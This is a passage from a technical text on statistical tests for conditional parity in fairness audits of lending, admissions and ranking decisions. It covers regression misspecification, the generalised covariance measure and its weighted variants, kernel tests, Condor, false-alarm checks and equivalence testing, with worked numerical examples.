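The most familiar approach is to assume a formula for the approval rate. In a logistic regression with income as the only covariate, the formula is

log-odds of approval = a + b × income + c × A.

The auditor estimates a, b and c from the file and tests whether c is zero. The estimates use every applicant, even those with no close match, which gives the test good power when the formula is right. But the formula assumes that the log-odds rise in a straight line with income and that being a woman shifts the line by the same amount at every income.

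Suppose income has three levels, coded 1, 2 and 3, and the bank approves 10% of applicants at the lowest level, 80% at the middle one and 90% at the highest, regardless of sex. Of the women, 60% have middle incomes and 20% are at each end. Of the men, 20% have middle incomes and 40% are at each end. In a large file with equal numbers of women and men, the regression would estimate women's odds of approval to be about 1.7 times those of men with the same income.

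Women don't actually have this advantage. The approval rate jumps from 10% at low incomes to 80% at middle incomes, then rises only to 90% at high incomes, so a straight line predicts too few approvals at middle incomes. Because most women have middle incomes, the regression compensates with a positive coefficient for women.

The same error can hide a real penalty. If the bank approved only 66% of middle-income women and kept every other rate the same, the estimate of c would be almost exactly zero. The auditor would report no difference between the sexes, even though the bank approved middle-income men 14 points more often.

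The file contains evidence of this mistake. In the first case, the fitted formula predicts that the bank approves 63% of men with middle incomes, but it actually approves 80%. An auditor should compare predicted and actual rates across the range of each covariate, separately for each group. A separate term for each income level would fix the problem here. With a continuous covariate, the auditor can add curves, but the more flexible the formula becomes, the more the test relies on assuming smoothness instead.

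A simple formula is easiest to defend when the bank used one. If the bank's documents show that it used a logistic scorecard to approve people, the auditor can fit the same formula with a term for sex added. Otherwise, convenience is a poor reason to assume a straight line. For a single credit score, Hore and colleagues' monotonicity assumption or small bins would usually be safer.

| Assumption | Suitable data | Warning sign |
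|---|---|---|
| None about similar applicants, since the test uses exact matches | A few categories with many applicants in each | Most strata contain one sex or one decision |
| Approval rates or group shares change slowly with X | One or two continuous covariates | The gap keeps shrinking as the bins get narrower |
| Approval never becomes less likely as the score rises | A credit score that the bank's policy rewards | Approval rates fall over part of the range |
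| The auditor knows the group share at each X | Many extra records of who applies | Predicted and actual group shares differ in some range of X |
| Approval follows a particular formula | Decisions from a scorecard of that form | Predicted and actual approval rates differ in some range of X |

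## Testing an average gap or the gap at every covariate value

Most of the tests in the previous section let the auditor choose the measure of disparity, and the examples usually used a single average. Conditional parity requires Δ(x) to be zero at every x, not just on average. Auditors average because individual strata are small.

Suppose 2,000 applicants fall into 50 bins by credit score, with 20 women and 20 men in each, and the bank approves about half of them. The standard error of the gap in one bin, the typical size of the chance error, is about 16 percentage points. For the average of the 50 gaps, it is about 2 points. If the bank approves women 10 points less often than men at every score, a test of the average will almost certainly detect it, though no single bin gives much evidence.

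### The generalised covariance measure

In the same paper as their impossibility theorem, Shah and Peters propose a test of an average that works with continuous covariates and needs no bins. They call it the generalised covariance measure (GCM). For the bank, the steps are:

1. Use X, without sex, to predict each applicant's chance of approval.
2. Use X to predict each applicant's chance of being a woman, which is the group share e(x).
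3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value of D or A. This gives two residuals for each applicant, the parts of D and A that X leaves unexplained.
4. Multiply each applicant's two residuals to get a product R.
5. Divide the mean of the products by its standard error.

The result is

T = √n × (mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).

If parity holds and the predictions are good enough, T follows a standard normal distribution in large files, so a 5% test rejects parity when T is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

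Take a stratum where the bank approves 70% of applicants and 60% of applicants are women. There are four kinds of applicant:

| Applicant | Residual of D | Residual of A | Product | Share of applicants under parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved woman | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 42% |
| Refused woman | −0.7 | 0.4 | −0.28 | 18% |
| Approved man | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.18 | 28% |
| Refused man | −0.7 | −0.6 | 0.42 | 12% |

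Under parity, the positive and negative products balance, so their mean is zero. If the bank instead approves 66% of the women and 76% of the men, the overall approval rate is still 70%, but the bank refuses more women and approves more men, so the mean product falls to −0.024.

The auditor can make the predictions with any method, from linear regression to machine learning. The level of the test depends on how accurately the method estimates the two probabilities. As the file grows, the errors must shrink fast enough that

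n × (mean squared error for approval) × (mean squared error for group share) → 0.

It is enough, for example, for each mean squared error to shrink faster than 1/√n, along with some milder technical conditions. Shah and Peters argue that statisticians are more used to choosing a good prediction method than to guessing the whole distribution of the data.

The condition involves a product because, under parity, an error in one prediction leaves the mean product at zero if the other prediction is right. If the approval estimate at some x is off by a and the group share by b, the mean product at that x is a × b. Suppose a file has 10,000 applicants, with approvals and sexes both split about evenly. If both estimates are five percentage points too high everywhere, the mean product is 0.0025, about equal to its standard error. A 5% test then wrongly rejects parity about 17% of the time. With errors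 of two points, the rate is barely above 5%.

Errors do the most damage when both predictions are wrong for the same applicants, for instance because both miss the same curve in the data. Scheidegger, Hörrmann and Bühlmann (2021), in *The Weighted Generalised Covariance Measure*, simulated this problem with ten covariates. When the regression method assumed that the covariates' effects were additive and they were not, the GCM rejected true null hypotheses too often.

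### What the GCM averages

For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, the mean product has a simple meaning. Write p₁ and p₀ for the approval rates of women and men at x, and e for the group share. The covariance of D and A at x is the probability that an applicant is an approved woman, minus what that probability would be if approval and sex were unrelated:

Cov(D, A | X=x) = e p₁ − e [e p₁ + (1 − e) p₀]

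= e(1 − e)(p₁ − p₀)

= e(x)(1 − e(x)) Δ(x).

The GCM therefore tests whether the average of e(x)(1 − e(x))Δ(x) over all applicants is zero. The weight e(1 − e) is largest, at 0.25, where the groups are evenly mixed. It is 0.09 where women make up a tenth of applicants, and about 0.01 where they make up a hundredth. This weighting is sensible if the aim is precision, because a stratum with very few women provides little evidence of how the bank treats them. Dividing the weighted average by the average weight converts it back to percentage points.

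In Berkeley's six largest departments, the average gap is four points in favor of women, and nearly all of it comes from Department 1, where few women applied. The GCM's weights cut that department's share of the total weight from 21% to 11%, and the average gap falls to about two points. The p-value is about 0.2, so a GCM test on these departments does not reject parity.

### Gaps that cancel

Suppose a university has two departments of equal size. One admits women at a rate 10 percentage points higher than men, and the other at a rate 10 points lower. The simple average of the gaps is zero, although parity fails in both departments. If half the applicants to each department are women, the GCM quantity weights the two gaps equally, so it is zero too. The GCM test will then reject parity only about 5% of the time, however many applications the auditor collects.

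Now suppose women are half the applicants to the first department and a tenth of the applicants to the second. The simple average is still zero, but the GCM quantity is

½ × 0.25 × 0.10 + ½ × 0.09 × (−0.10) = 0.008.

With 10,000 applicants and admission rates near 50%, the standard error is about 0.002, so the test will usually reject parity. The university treats people as it did before, and the auditor now detects the unequal treatment only because different people applied.

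Conversely, with the same group shares, gaps of +9 points in the first department and −25 in the second give a GCM quantity of exactly zero but a simple average of 8 points against women. An auditor who fails to reject parity with the GCM therefore can't assume that the average gap is small under another weighting.

Positive and negative gaps can also cancel when the covariate is continuous, rather than a category such as department. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* gives an example in which the dependence between two variables changes smoothly from positive to negative as the covariate changes, and the average is zero.

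Gaps rarely cancel exactly by accident, but an organization may choose its rule to meet a constraint on the average gap. *Masking Causality and Conditional Dependence* (Yang, Xiao and Mazaheri, 2026) shows that a rule optimized under an average constraint alone will typically break parity within strata.

### Changing the weights

One remedy is to multiply each applicant's product by a further weight w(x), which can be negative. In the example with two evenly mixed departments, a weight of +1 in the first and −1 in the second changes the average from zero to 0.025. Under parity, the weighted average is still zero for any w, so the auditor can test it the same way.

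The auditor usually doesn't know where the gap changes sign. Scheidegger and colleagues offer two methods that don't require knowing this. The first uses several fixed weights, such as −1 below a chosen credit score and +1 above it, with a different cut-off for each weight. It also includes a weight of 1 everywhere, which gives the ordinary GCM. If the weighted average is zero for every possible cut-off, the gap is zero at every score where both sexes apply. In practice, a test can use only a few cut-offs, so it can still miss a gap that changes sign many times.

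Each extra weight adds another chance of a false alarm. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. Scheidegger and colleagues use eight weights for one covariate, which under this correction raises the threshold for the largest T from 1.96 to about 2.73. For ten covariates they use 71 weights, which raises it to about 3.4. They recommend a less severe correction that accounts for how strongly the tests overlap.

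Their second method learns the weights. The auditor splits the file at random, uses one part to estimate the sign of the gap at each x, and runs the test on the rest with those signs as weights. If the signs are right, the test measures the average of e(x)(1 − e(x))|Δ(x)|, which is the total violation V from Sutherland's test. With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, its power approaches 100% against every violation of parity, as long as the predictions are accurate enough and the auditor can learn the signs. This result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems because it depends on those conditions.

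The auditor has to keep the two parts of the file separate. Someone who chose the signs using the same applicants could make every product positive, and would then find a disparity at any bank. But splitting leaves fewer records for the test. Scheidegger and colleagues set aside 30% of the records in their simulations to learn the signs, which makes the standard error about 20% larger. If the gap has the same sign at every covariate value, the auditor loses this precision without gaining anything from the split.

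On real data, neither approach always detects more relationships. Scheidegger and colleagues tested which variables remained related to an outcome after controlling for all the others. For Boston house prices, the GCM detected five such variables and each weighted test detected three. For the simulated power output of wave-energy farms, symmetry suggests that either all 32 position variables matter or none do. The GCM detected none, the test with learned signs detected 11, and the test with fixed weights detected all 32.

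Searching for a gap can also pick up errors in the predictions. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* shows this with the KCI, a kernel test that includes the GCM as nearly a special case. When the predictions came from only 200 records, some settings of the test raised far too many false alarms, and choosing the setting that appeared to have the most power tended to pick one of these. With 1,000 records, the false alarm rate stayed under control. The paper concludes that learned signs involve essentially the same trade-off between power and false alarms.

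Squaring the gaps also stops them from cancelling. Lundborg, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing*, start from the average squared difference between the approval rate given both X and sex and the approval rate given X alone. For two groups this equals the average of

e(x)(1 − e(x)) Δ(x)²,

which is zero only if there is no gap anywhere that both groups apply. Testing it directly is awkward, because the usual normal approximation fails when the true value is zero, and that is exactly the case the auditor needs for setting a threshold.

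Lundborg and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting the file in half. The auditor uses one half to estimate how the gap varies with x, then checks whether decisions in the other half lean in the estimated direction. This gives more weight to values of x where the estimated gap is large, whereas learned signs give all estimated gaps equal weight. The result depends on how the file happens to be split, so they recommend a version of the test that reduces this dependence.

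### Testing every stratum

If X takes only a few values, the auditor can test each stratum and correct for the number of tests. In Berkeley's department 1, the 20-point gap in favor of women has a p-value of about 0.00005. Multiplying by six for the six departments gives 0.0003, so this approach rejects parity. The GCM did not reject it on the same applicants because it gave department 1 less weight, and because gaps of four and three points against women in two other departments partly offset the gap in department 1.

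The correction greatly reduces the chance of detecting a disparity that is small and widespread. The table gives each test's approximate chance of detecting two kinds of disparity in the earlier file of 2,000 applicants in 50 bins. In the second row, the bank approves 85% of men and 15% of women in one bin and treats the sexes alike in the others.

| Disparity against women | Test of the average gap | 50 corrected tests |
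|---|---|---|
| 10 points in every bin | 99% | 18% |
| 70 points in one bin | 10% | 94% |

An auditor can also combine the strata by dividing each gap by its standard error, squaring the results and adding them up, so that gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. For the six Berkeley departments, this test gives a p-value of about 0.003. It is less sensitive than the corrected tests to an extreme gap in one stratum, but more sensitive to moderate gaps in several.

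Rejecting parity in this way doesn't show that the gaps have opposite signs. To show that, the auditor tests separately for gaps in favor of women and gaps against them, corrects each set of tests for the number of strata, and concludes that both kinds of gap exist only if each set contains a rejection. In Berkeley's six largest departments, the evidence of a gap in favor of women is strong, but the largest gaps against them are only about one standard error from zero, so the auditor can't conclude that the signs differ. This test has low power because the gaps in each direction must be large enough to detect separately.

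### Measuring distances between distributions

For interest rates or credit scores, the GCM and the projected covariance measure compare only average values. They would miss a bank that charges every man 8%, half the women 6% and the other half 10%. Some newer tests check for a wider range of differences. *The Generalised Kernel Covariance Measure* (Bergen, Sejdinovic and Didelez, 2026) presents one of these, a kernel version of the GCM designed to work with many regression methods. For rankings, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* introduces Condor, which measures how much a ranking depends on protected attributes after accounting for task-relevant features.

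*Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues, 2025) measures the size of a disparity by comparing whole distributions. It mainly uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the interest-rate example, each woman's rate must move two percentage points to match the men's, so the distance is two points. For a yes-or-no decision, the distance is the size of the gap, |Δ(x)|. Distances are never negative, so opposite gaps at different values of x can't cancel when the distances are averaged.

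The auditor then combines the distances for the separate strata into

( Σ q(x) × distance(x)^p )^(1/p),

where the weights q(x) add up to one. With p = 1 this is an ordinary weighted average. Larger values of p give more influence to the worst strata, and as p goes to infinity only the largest distance counts.

The choice of weights can matter a great deal. Ghassemi and colleagues describe a lender with ten times as many female applicants as male, where most of the women have high incomes and most of the men have low incomes. The lender treats the sexes alike at high incomes but approves low-income men less often than low-income women. Suppose 800 women and 10 men have high incomes, 200 women and 90 men have low incomes, and the gap in approval rates at low incomes is 20 percentage points.

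| How the auditor combines the two strata | Disparity, in points |
|---|---|
| By number of applicants | 5 |
| Equally | 10 |
| By the average of the two groups' income distributions | 11 |
| With the GCM's weights | 17 |
| Largest gap only | 20 |

Weighting by applicants makes the disparity look small, even though it affects nine in ten of the men.

Another problem is that chance always pushes these measures up. In the file with 20 women and 20 men per bin, an even-handed bank would have an average absolute gap of about 13 points, and its largest gap would typically be around 40. An auditor who reported either number as a disparity would wrongly accuse the bank. The auditor can estimate how large the measure gets by chance by shuffling the sex labels within bins and recomputing it.

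Continuous covariates need bins here too. Ghassemi and colleagues suggest that a future definition might avoid bins by limiting how far decisions can differ between people with similar covariates, but they don't specify the details.

### When an average is enough

An average gap is the right target for estimating a total, such as how many men lost a loan because of the disparity. Each covariate value should then be weighted by its share of the affected group. In the lender example, averaging over the 100 men gives a gap of 18 percentage points, or about 18 lost loans. The GCM's 17 points happens to be close, but its weights reflect where comparisons are most precise and don't correspond to any group of applicants.

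Averages also work well when the auditor expects the gaps to favor the same group at every covariate value. Ghassemi and colleagues give an example in which a bank favors men by 20 percentage points at each of three income levels, but approves half of the men and half of the women overall because the women have higher incomes. A test of demographic parity would find no gap, but any positively weighted average of the three gaps is 20 points, which the GCM would detect easily.

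If the bank claims to satisfy conditional parity, or if a particular applicant complains, the auditor needs to test for parity in every stratum. A low-income woman refused because of her sex does not benefit when the bank favors high-income women. An auditor who wants to check both can test the average gap at the 2.5% level and the strata, taken together, at 2.5%, which keeps the overall false alarm rate within 5%. If the strata are too small to test separately, the auditor should say that the audit tested an average and state the weights.

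## Running a test and measuring its false alarms

An auditor who wants to detect gaps in both directions without choosing bins or weights can use the kernel conditional independence test (KCI). Like the GCM, it subtracts the parts of D and A that X predicts. The GCM then averages the remainder across the whole file, whereas the KCI checks for patterns among people with similar X. This makes the KCI sensitive both to gaps that would cancel in an average and to errors in the predictions, so the auditor needs to measure how often it raises false alarms.

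### How the KCI works

For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, the steps are:

1. On one part of the file, learn to predict D and A from X.
2. On the rest of the file, compute each applicant's product of residuals, R, as in the GCM.
3. For every pair of applicants, multiply their two values of R, then multiply the result by a number k that measures how similar their covariates are.
4. Average over all pairs.

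In symbols, for applicants i and j,

KCI = average over pairs of k(xᵢ, xⱼ) × Rᵢ × Rⱼ.

The function k is the kernel. A common choice for a single covariate is

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−(xᵢ − xⱼ)² / 2ℓ²),

where the lengthscale ℓ sets how close two people must be to count as similar. With a lengthscale of 10 points of credit score, a pair 10 points apart gets a weight of 0.61, and a pair 30 points apart gets 0.01.

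In the university with two evenly mixed departments, one favoring women by 10 points and the other favoring men by 10, R averages 0.025 in the first department and −0.025 in the second. The product of two applicants' R values averages 0.000625 if they applied to the same department and −0.000625 if they applied to different ones. If k is 1 for every pair, these products cancel, and the KCI is the square of the GCM's average, which is zero. If k is 0 for applicants to different departments, only the positive products remain, and the KCI is about 0.0003.

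To find out whether chance could produce a KCI this large, the auditor flips a coin for each applicant, reverses the sign of that applicant's R if it lands tails, and recomputes the KCI. The auditor repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of repetitions that give a larger KCI than the original data. This works because R averages zero at every x if parity holds and the predictions are right, so reversing signs at random should make little difference. For interest rates or ranks, the test can also use a kernel on D to compare whole distributions.

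### Prediction errors that look like discrimination

If the auditor knew the true approval rates and group shares, the impossibility theorem would not apply to the KCI. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* proves that a version of the test would then keep its false alarm rate at or below the chosen level at every sample size and, with enough data, detect any violation. The difficulty comes entirely from having to estimate those rates and shares.

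Its experiments show how much this can raise the false alarm rate. In one, the researchers simulated three covariates and two conditionally independent variables, using 200 records to learn the predictions and another 200 for the test. When both variables depended on the same covariate, a test at the 5% level raised a false alarm in 21% of 100 runs. When they depended on different covariates, the rate was 10%. The 10% rate is weaker evidence of a problem, because a sound 5% test would produce ten or more false alarms in 100 runs about 3% of the time.

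The shared covariate matters because, as with the GCM, if the two predictions are off by a and b at the same x, R averages a × b there, and the KCI can't distinguish that from a real gap.

Better predictions reduce the problem, as the earlier comparison of 200 and 1,000 training records showed. That simulation had one covariate, and the excess false alarms with 200 records appeared only at some lengthscales.

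The lengthscale also affects power. The researchers chose the one that maximized the ratio of KCI to its estimated standard deviation on the training records. In the one-covariate problem, the tuned KCI found disparities that the GCM and an untuned KCI mostly missed. When predictions were poor, it also tended to pick up the prediction errors, though not always. With three covariates, tuning could raise false alarms further when the two variables depended on different covariates. It slightly reduced them when the two variables depended on the same covariate, probably because the tuned test ignored the two irrelevant ones.

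Splitting the records into training and test sets doesn't prevent this. It keeps the kernel from fitting the quirks of the applicants in the test, but a formula that overestimates approval by five points for people with a score of 620 will do the same for new people with that score. A kernel that has learned to find such errors in the training records will therefore find them in the test records too.

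A larger test set makes this worse. In the earlier GCM example, where both predictions were five points too high, the false alarm rate would rise from about 17% with 10,000 applicants to almost 90% with 100,000. The KCI is also affected by errors that would cancel out in the GCM's average, such as when the product a × b is positive at low scores and negative at high ones.

On real data, a test's result can depend on the predictor. An earlier study had used photographs to test whether particular regions of the face carry information about age that the rest of the face doesn't, and had found p-values above 5%. The researchers reran the test with the same network, but trained it from scratch instead of starting with a version already trained on other images. It predicted age less accurately, and the p-values fell for every region.

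When an auditor monitors a bank month after month, an error too small to affect one test can eventually cause a false alarm. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* treats such an audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets part of it that each new batch of decisions will show the dependence suggested by earlier batches. If parity holds and the bets are fair, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, so the auditor can stop and reject parity if that happens. The method deducts an estimated amount from each payoff to keep the bets from favoring the auditor under parity. This greatly reduced false alarms in experiments, but the 5% guarantee is exact only if the deduction is exact.

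### Condor, a test for rankings

In *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*, Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026) evaluate Condor on a problem where the auditor has only a ranked list, such as a list of job applicants, and each person's covariates and protected attributes. The auditor can't submit new cases to the system that produced the list.

Condor calculates how similar each pair of people is in X, in their protected attributes and in rank. It removes the part of the other two that X predicts, and turns what remains into distances between people. It then measures whether people who are far apart in one set of distances tend to be far apart in the other. The resulting score lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 0 under parity as the list grows.

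Scores from different datasets aren't comparable, so Condor converts them to p-values with a conditional randomization test. The test redraws the protected attributes 1,000 times from an estimated distribution given X. It keeps the whole ranking fixed, so it doesn't matter that each person's rank depends on everyone else's. The published formula doesn't count the observed data among the draws, so it can give a p-value of zero. Without approximations, doubling the length of the list increases the running time about eightfold.

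The calibration depends on how accurate the estimated distribution is. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) notes that existing worst-case bounds often greatly overstate how much estimation error increases false alarms, so an auditor will usually learn more from simulations than from these bounds.

Like the GCM, Condor can miss effects that run in opposite directions. Its score depends on an average over X, by the formula in Ferrara and colleagues' proof, so such effects can cancel. Suppose a list has equal numbers of women with degrees, women without degrees, men with degrees and men without degrees. If women with degrees and men without degrees fill the top half at random, and everyone else fills the bottom half, the score for a large list is close to zero.

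In the synthetic experiments, Ferrara and colleagues generated 1,000 people and ranked them by a mixture of their covariates and protected attributes. Condor gave high p-values when the protected attributes had no weight and low or borderline ones when they had some. The KCI wrongly rejected parity in a few settings, and partial distance correlation, an older method that also works with distances between people, did so in nearly all settings. These results are p-values for particular settings. An auditor would need rejection rates over many repeated files to know whether Condor's false alarm rate is 5% or, for example, 15%.

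The researchers then built rankings from real data on 6,172 criminal defendants and 48,842 people in a census dataset, again controlling the weight on the protected attributes. As the weight increased, Condor, the KCI and partial distance correlation became more likely to reject parity. To check for false alarms, the researchers replaced the protected attribute with random noise. Condor gave high p-values at every weight, but the KCI and partial distance correlation still rejected parity.

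This is a serious failure, because noise is easy to predict correctly. It doesn't show that every version of the KCI is unreliable. The researchers used an implementation from a public software library, and Bergen and colleagues report that kernel tests are poorly calibrated when nobody has tuned their regressions. But an auditor who applied the same software to these files would have reported discrimination in decisions made by a random number generator.

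### Condor's causal reading

Ferrara and colleagues combine Condor with a test of demographic parity, which ignores X, and interpret the four possible results as follows:

| | Condor doesn't reject parity given X | Condor rejects parity given X |
|---|---|---|
| **Demographic parity not rejected** | No influence | Causally impossible |
| **Demographic parity rejected** | Influence only through X | Direct influence |

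They assume that X affects the ranking, that the ranking doesn't affect X, and that nothing affects both the protected attribute and the ranking. They also assume that only X and the protected attribute were available for the ranking. This assumption often fails. The bank that ignored group membership and looked at unrecorded savings would fall in the "direct influence" cell, because savings differed between the groups.

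The result in the "impossible" cell can occur even if the file is complete. In Ghassemi and colleagues' example, a bank favored men at every income level but approved half of each sex overall, so demographic parity holds and conditional parity fails. An auditor who trusted the table would dismiss clear evidence of discrimination as a fault in the test. The proof fails in this case because it relies on the assumption that any open causal path produces an overall association, but two paths can cancel each other out.

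The experiments also show the danger of reading a high p-value as "no influence". In the rankings of defendants, every method returned "no influence" when the weight on the protected attributes was small but not zero. The researchers count this as correct for weights up to 0.5, but the methods missed an influence that the researchers had added. That influence may have been small, since even a weight of 0.4 moves few people in the ranking if the protected component varies little. At intermediate weights, some results were classified as "influence only through X" although the added influence was direct, probably because the test of demographic parity had more power and detected it first.

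In a final experiment, Ferrara and colleagues used the outcome column of five public datasets as the ranking. Their test flagged race as a direct influence on income in the census data. But no system had ranked these people using only the recorded columns, so any factor missing from the data that affects income and differs by race could explain the result.

### Checking a test on the auditor's own file

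A test that works on defendant data or census records may fail on the bank's file. The auditor can check by running the test on altered copies of that file for which she already knows the right answer.

The simplest copy is a negative control, in which coin flips replace the sex column. The auditor should make many such copies, because even a sound 5% test will reject on one in twenty of them. With 1,000 copies, the measured rejection rate is typically within about 0.7 percentage points of the true one. A test that rejects on much more than 5% of the copies is unusable. Passing is weaker evidence, because a coin flip has the same probability at every income. Almost any method estimates that probability well, so b is close to zero, and so is a × b, even if the method predicts approvals badly.

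A more demanding check keeps everyone's real covariates and sex but simulates the decisions. The auditor estimates approval rates from X alone and draws new decisions at those rates. Parity then holds by construction, but women and men still differ in income as they do in the real data. To measure power, the auditor can add a gap of known size by lowering women's approval rates and raising men's.

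The earlier example with three income levels, where a straight line predicted too few approvals at middle incomes, shows what these checks can reveal. The table gives approximate rejection rates for a 5% GCM test on 1,000 applicants, half of them women. The auditor predicts both approval and sex from income, either with a straight line or separately for each income level. The planted gaps leave the overall approval rate at each income unchanged.

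| Altered file | Straight line | Separate levels |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips instead of sex, no gap | 5% | 5% |
| Real sexes, no gap | nearly 100% | 5% |
| 5 points against women at every income | 92% | 59% |
| 10 points against women at every income | 34% | 99% |
| 10 points for women at low incomes, 10 against at high incomes | nearly 100% | 5% |

The straight-line version passes the coin-flip check but fails badly with the real sexes. As before, it finds apparent favoritism toward women. A real gap against women partly offsets this, so the test becomes less likely to reject. Nearly all of the rejections in the 92% figure would wrongly point to bias in favor of women. Predicting each level separately fixes the false alarms. The auditor also learns that this version will catch nearly every 10-point gap but miss many 5-point ones, and that it can't detect gaps that cancel each other out.

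The auditor should simulate decisions with a more flexible method than the test uses. If the auditor had used a straight line to simulate them, the straight-line test would have shown a false alarm rate of about 5%, because its formula would have been right for the simulated bank even if it was wrong for the real bank.

Pan, de Mathelin and Tansey (2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Conditional Independence Tests*, automate the search for difficult cases. Their method keeps the observed covariates and searches a chosen family of formulas for the simulated responses that give a test its highest error rate. It then tightens the threshold until the error rate in that worst case is acceptable. For example, if a nominal 5% test has a 12% false alarm rate and a nominal 2% test has a 5% rate, the auditor would reject parity only for p-values below 0.02. In experiments with gene-expression data, this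 brought the share of false discoveries back to its target. The correction can be too weak if the family doesn't include anything like the bank's real rule, but guarding against every formula in a very broad family can greatly reduce the test's power.

Auditors can also use the planted gaps to publish a figure such as the smallest gap that the test would detect 80% of the time. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes a similar limit for small groups, a "no-power zone" where the data are insufficient to reject fairness.

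Using more than one prediction method gives some protection against errors that the simulations miss. Bergen and colleagues simulated four settings with conditional independence, seven covariates and between 500 and 2,000 records. Their kernel test with random forests, which predict by averaging many decision trees, had a false alarm rate near 5% in three of them. In the fourth, where both variables followed the same rapid wave in one covariate, the rate approached 5% as the number of records grew, while most other tests kept rejecting even with 2,000 records. Random forests alone don't ensure a low false alarm rate, since the GCM also used them and raised too many false alarms in several settings. Bergen and colleagues' test, which averages over X to limit false alarms, had below-average power when the relationships were linear.

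If the auditor runs five versions of a test and reports the smallest p-value, the false alarm rate can reach 25% even if each version is valid at the 5% level. It is safer to reject parity only if two versions with different prediction methods both reject it. The false alarm rate then stays within 5% as long as at least one version is valid, but the test loses some power.

The auditor should choose this rule before seeing the results. None of the checks above requires looking at the real decisions and sexes together, so the auditor can complete them first and then write down the covariates, the prediction methods, how to choose the kernel, the level, and what to do if the versions disagree. If the simulated false alarm rate is still too high, the auditor can use more records to learn the predictions or tighten the threshold before running the test on the real file.

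## Reading a pass or a failure, with a case from car insurance

Suppose the auditor has checked the test on altered copies of the file, run it on the real one, and failed to reject parity. The bank would like to announce that it treats women and men alike. Whether the result supports that claim depends largely on how small a gap the test could have detected.

### The smallest detectable gap

With n people in each group and an approval rate of p, the smallest gap that a 5% test detects 80% of the time is about

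(1.96 + 0.84) × √( 2p(1 − p) / n ).

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. *KAISEN* (2026), which presents an audit method for clinical risk models, uses this formula with n set to the size of the smallest group. For equal opportunity, n includes only people with the relevant outcome, such as applicants who would repay.

If the bank approves about half of its applicants and the file holds 4,000 women and 4,000 men, the smallest detectable gap is 3.1 percentage points. Splitting the applicants into ten equal income bands, with 400 of each sex per band, raises the smallest detectable gap within a band to 9.9 points. A Bonferroni correction for ten tests raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.81 and the smallest detectable gap to 12.9 points.

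The pooled test of the average doesn't make up for this. A 10-point gap in one band and none in the others moves the average by one point, which the test would detect only about 15% of the time.

Gaps are harder to detect when the groups differ in size. If the file's 8,000 people were 7,600 men and 400 women, the smallest detectable gap would rise from 3.1 points to 7.2. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to plan for unequal groups. Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. If a bank refuses 80% of all applicants, a 5% test wouldn't reject parity even if the bank refused all 13 members of a subgroup, because that would happen by chance about 5.5% of the time. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for different group sizes and refusal rates.

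These figures are for planning an audit. Once the results are in, a confidence interval is more informative, because it gives the range of gaps that the data still allow. A fair summary of a pass might read:

> The audit compared 4,000 women with 4,000 men in ten income bands. On average, the bank approved women 1 percentage point less often, with a 95% interval from 3.2 points less often to 1.2 points more often. Within a single band, the audit could easily have missed a gap smaller than 13 points. The file did not include applicants' savings.

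*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends that auditors report intervals, group sizes and detectable gaps together, and treat a subgroup without a significant result as unresolved. If harm is suspected in a group too small to test, the paper suggests looking at other evidence, such as the features the procedure uses and documented practice.

### Equivalence tests and the burden of proof

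A bank that wants to show approximate parity needs a different test, called an equivalence test. The null hypothesis is that the gap is at least as large as some tolerance, and the bank needs evidence that it is smaller. The usual version runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for a gap that large against women and one for a gap that large against men. The bank passes if both tests reject their null hypotheses, which is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within the tolerance.

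Suppose the tolerance is 5 points. For the full file, the 90% interval extends 1.8 points either side of the observed gap, so the bank passes if that gap is below about 3.2 points. In a band with 400 men and 400 women, the interval extends 5.8 points either side, which is more than the tolerance, so the bank can't pass even if the observed gap is zero.

The bank would need about 540 applicants of each sex in a band to be able to pass there at all, and an even-handed bank would need about 1,700 of each to pass 80% of the time. Since the tolerance has to hold at every x, the bank has to pass in all ten bands. An even-handed bank would need about 3,100 of each sex per band, or 62,000 applicants altogether, to have an 80% chance of passing in all ten.

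Auditors can also use a tolerance without putting the burden of proof on the bank. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), the null hypothesis is that the disparity lies within the tolerance, so the auditor has to prove a violation. The table gives the approximate chance that the bank fails each of the three tests, for a tolerance of 5 points.

| | No gap, 4,000 per group | 2 points, 4,000 per group | 8 points, 4,000 per group | No gap, 400 per group | 8 points, 400 per group |
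|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor must show that there is a gap | 5% | 43% | nearly 100% | 5% | 62% |
| Auditor must show that the gap exceeds 5 points | under 1% | under 1% | 85% | under 1% | 21% |
| Bank must show that the gap is below 5 points | under 1% | 15% | nearly 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first test ignores the tolerance, so a bank with a large enough file will fail over a trivial gap. With 100,000 people per group, the test would detect a one-point gap 99% of the time. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) objects that firms with acceptable disparities can't get a clean result, and argues that the firm should bear the burden of proof because it controls the system. A firm that has to prove its case also gains nothing from keeping poor records. Under the other two tests, a small or messy file makes a pass more likely.

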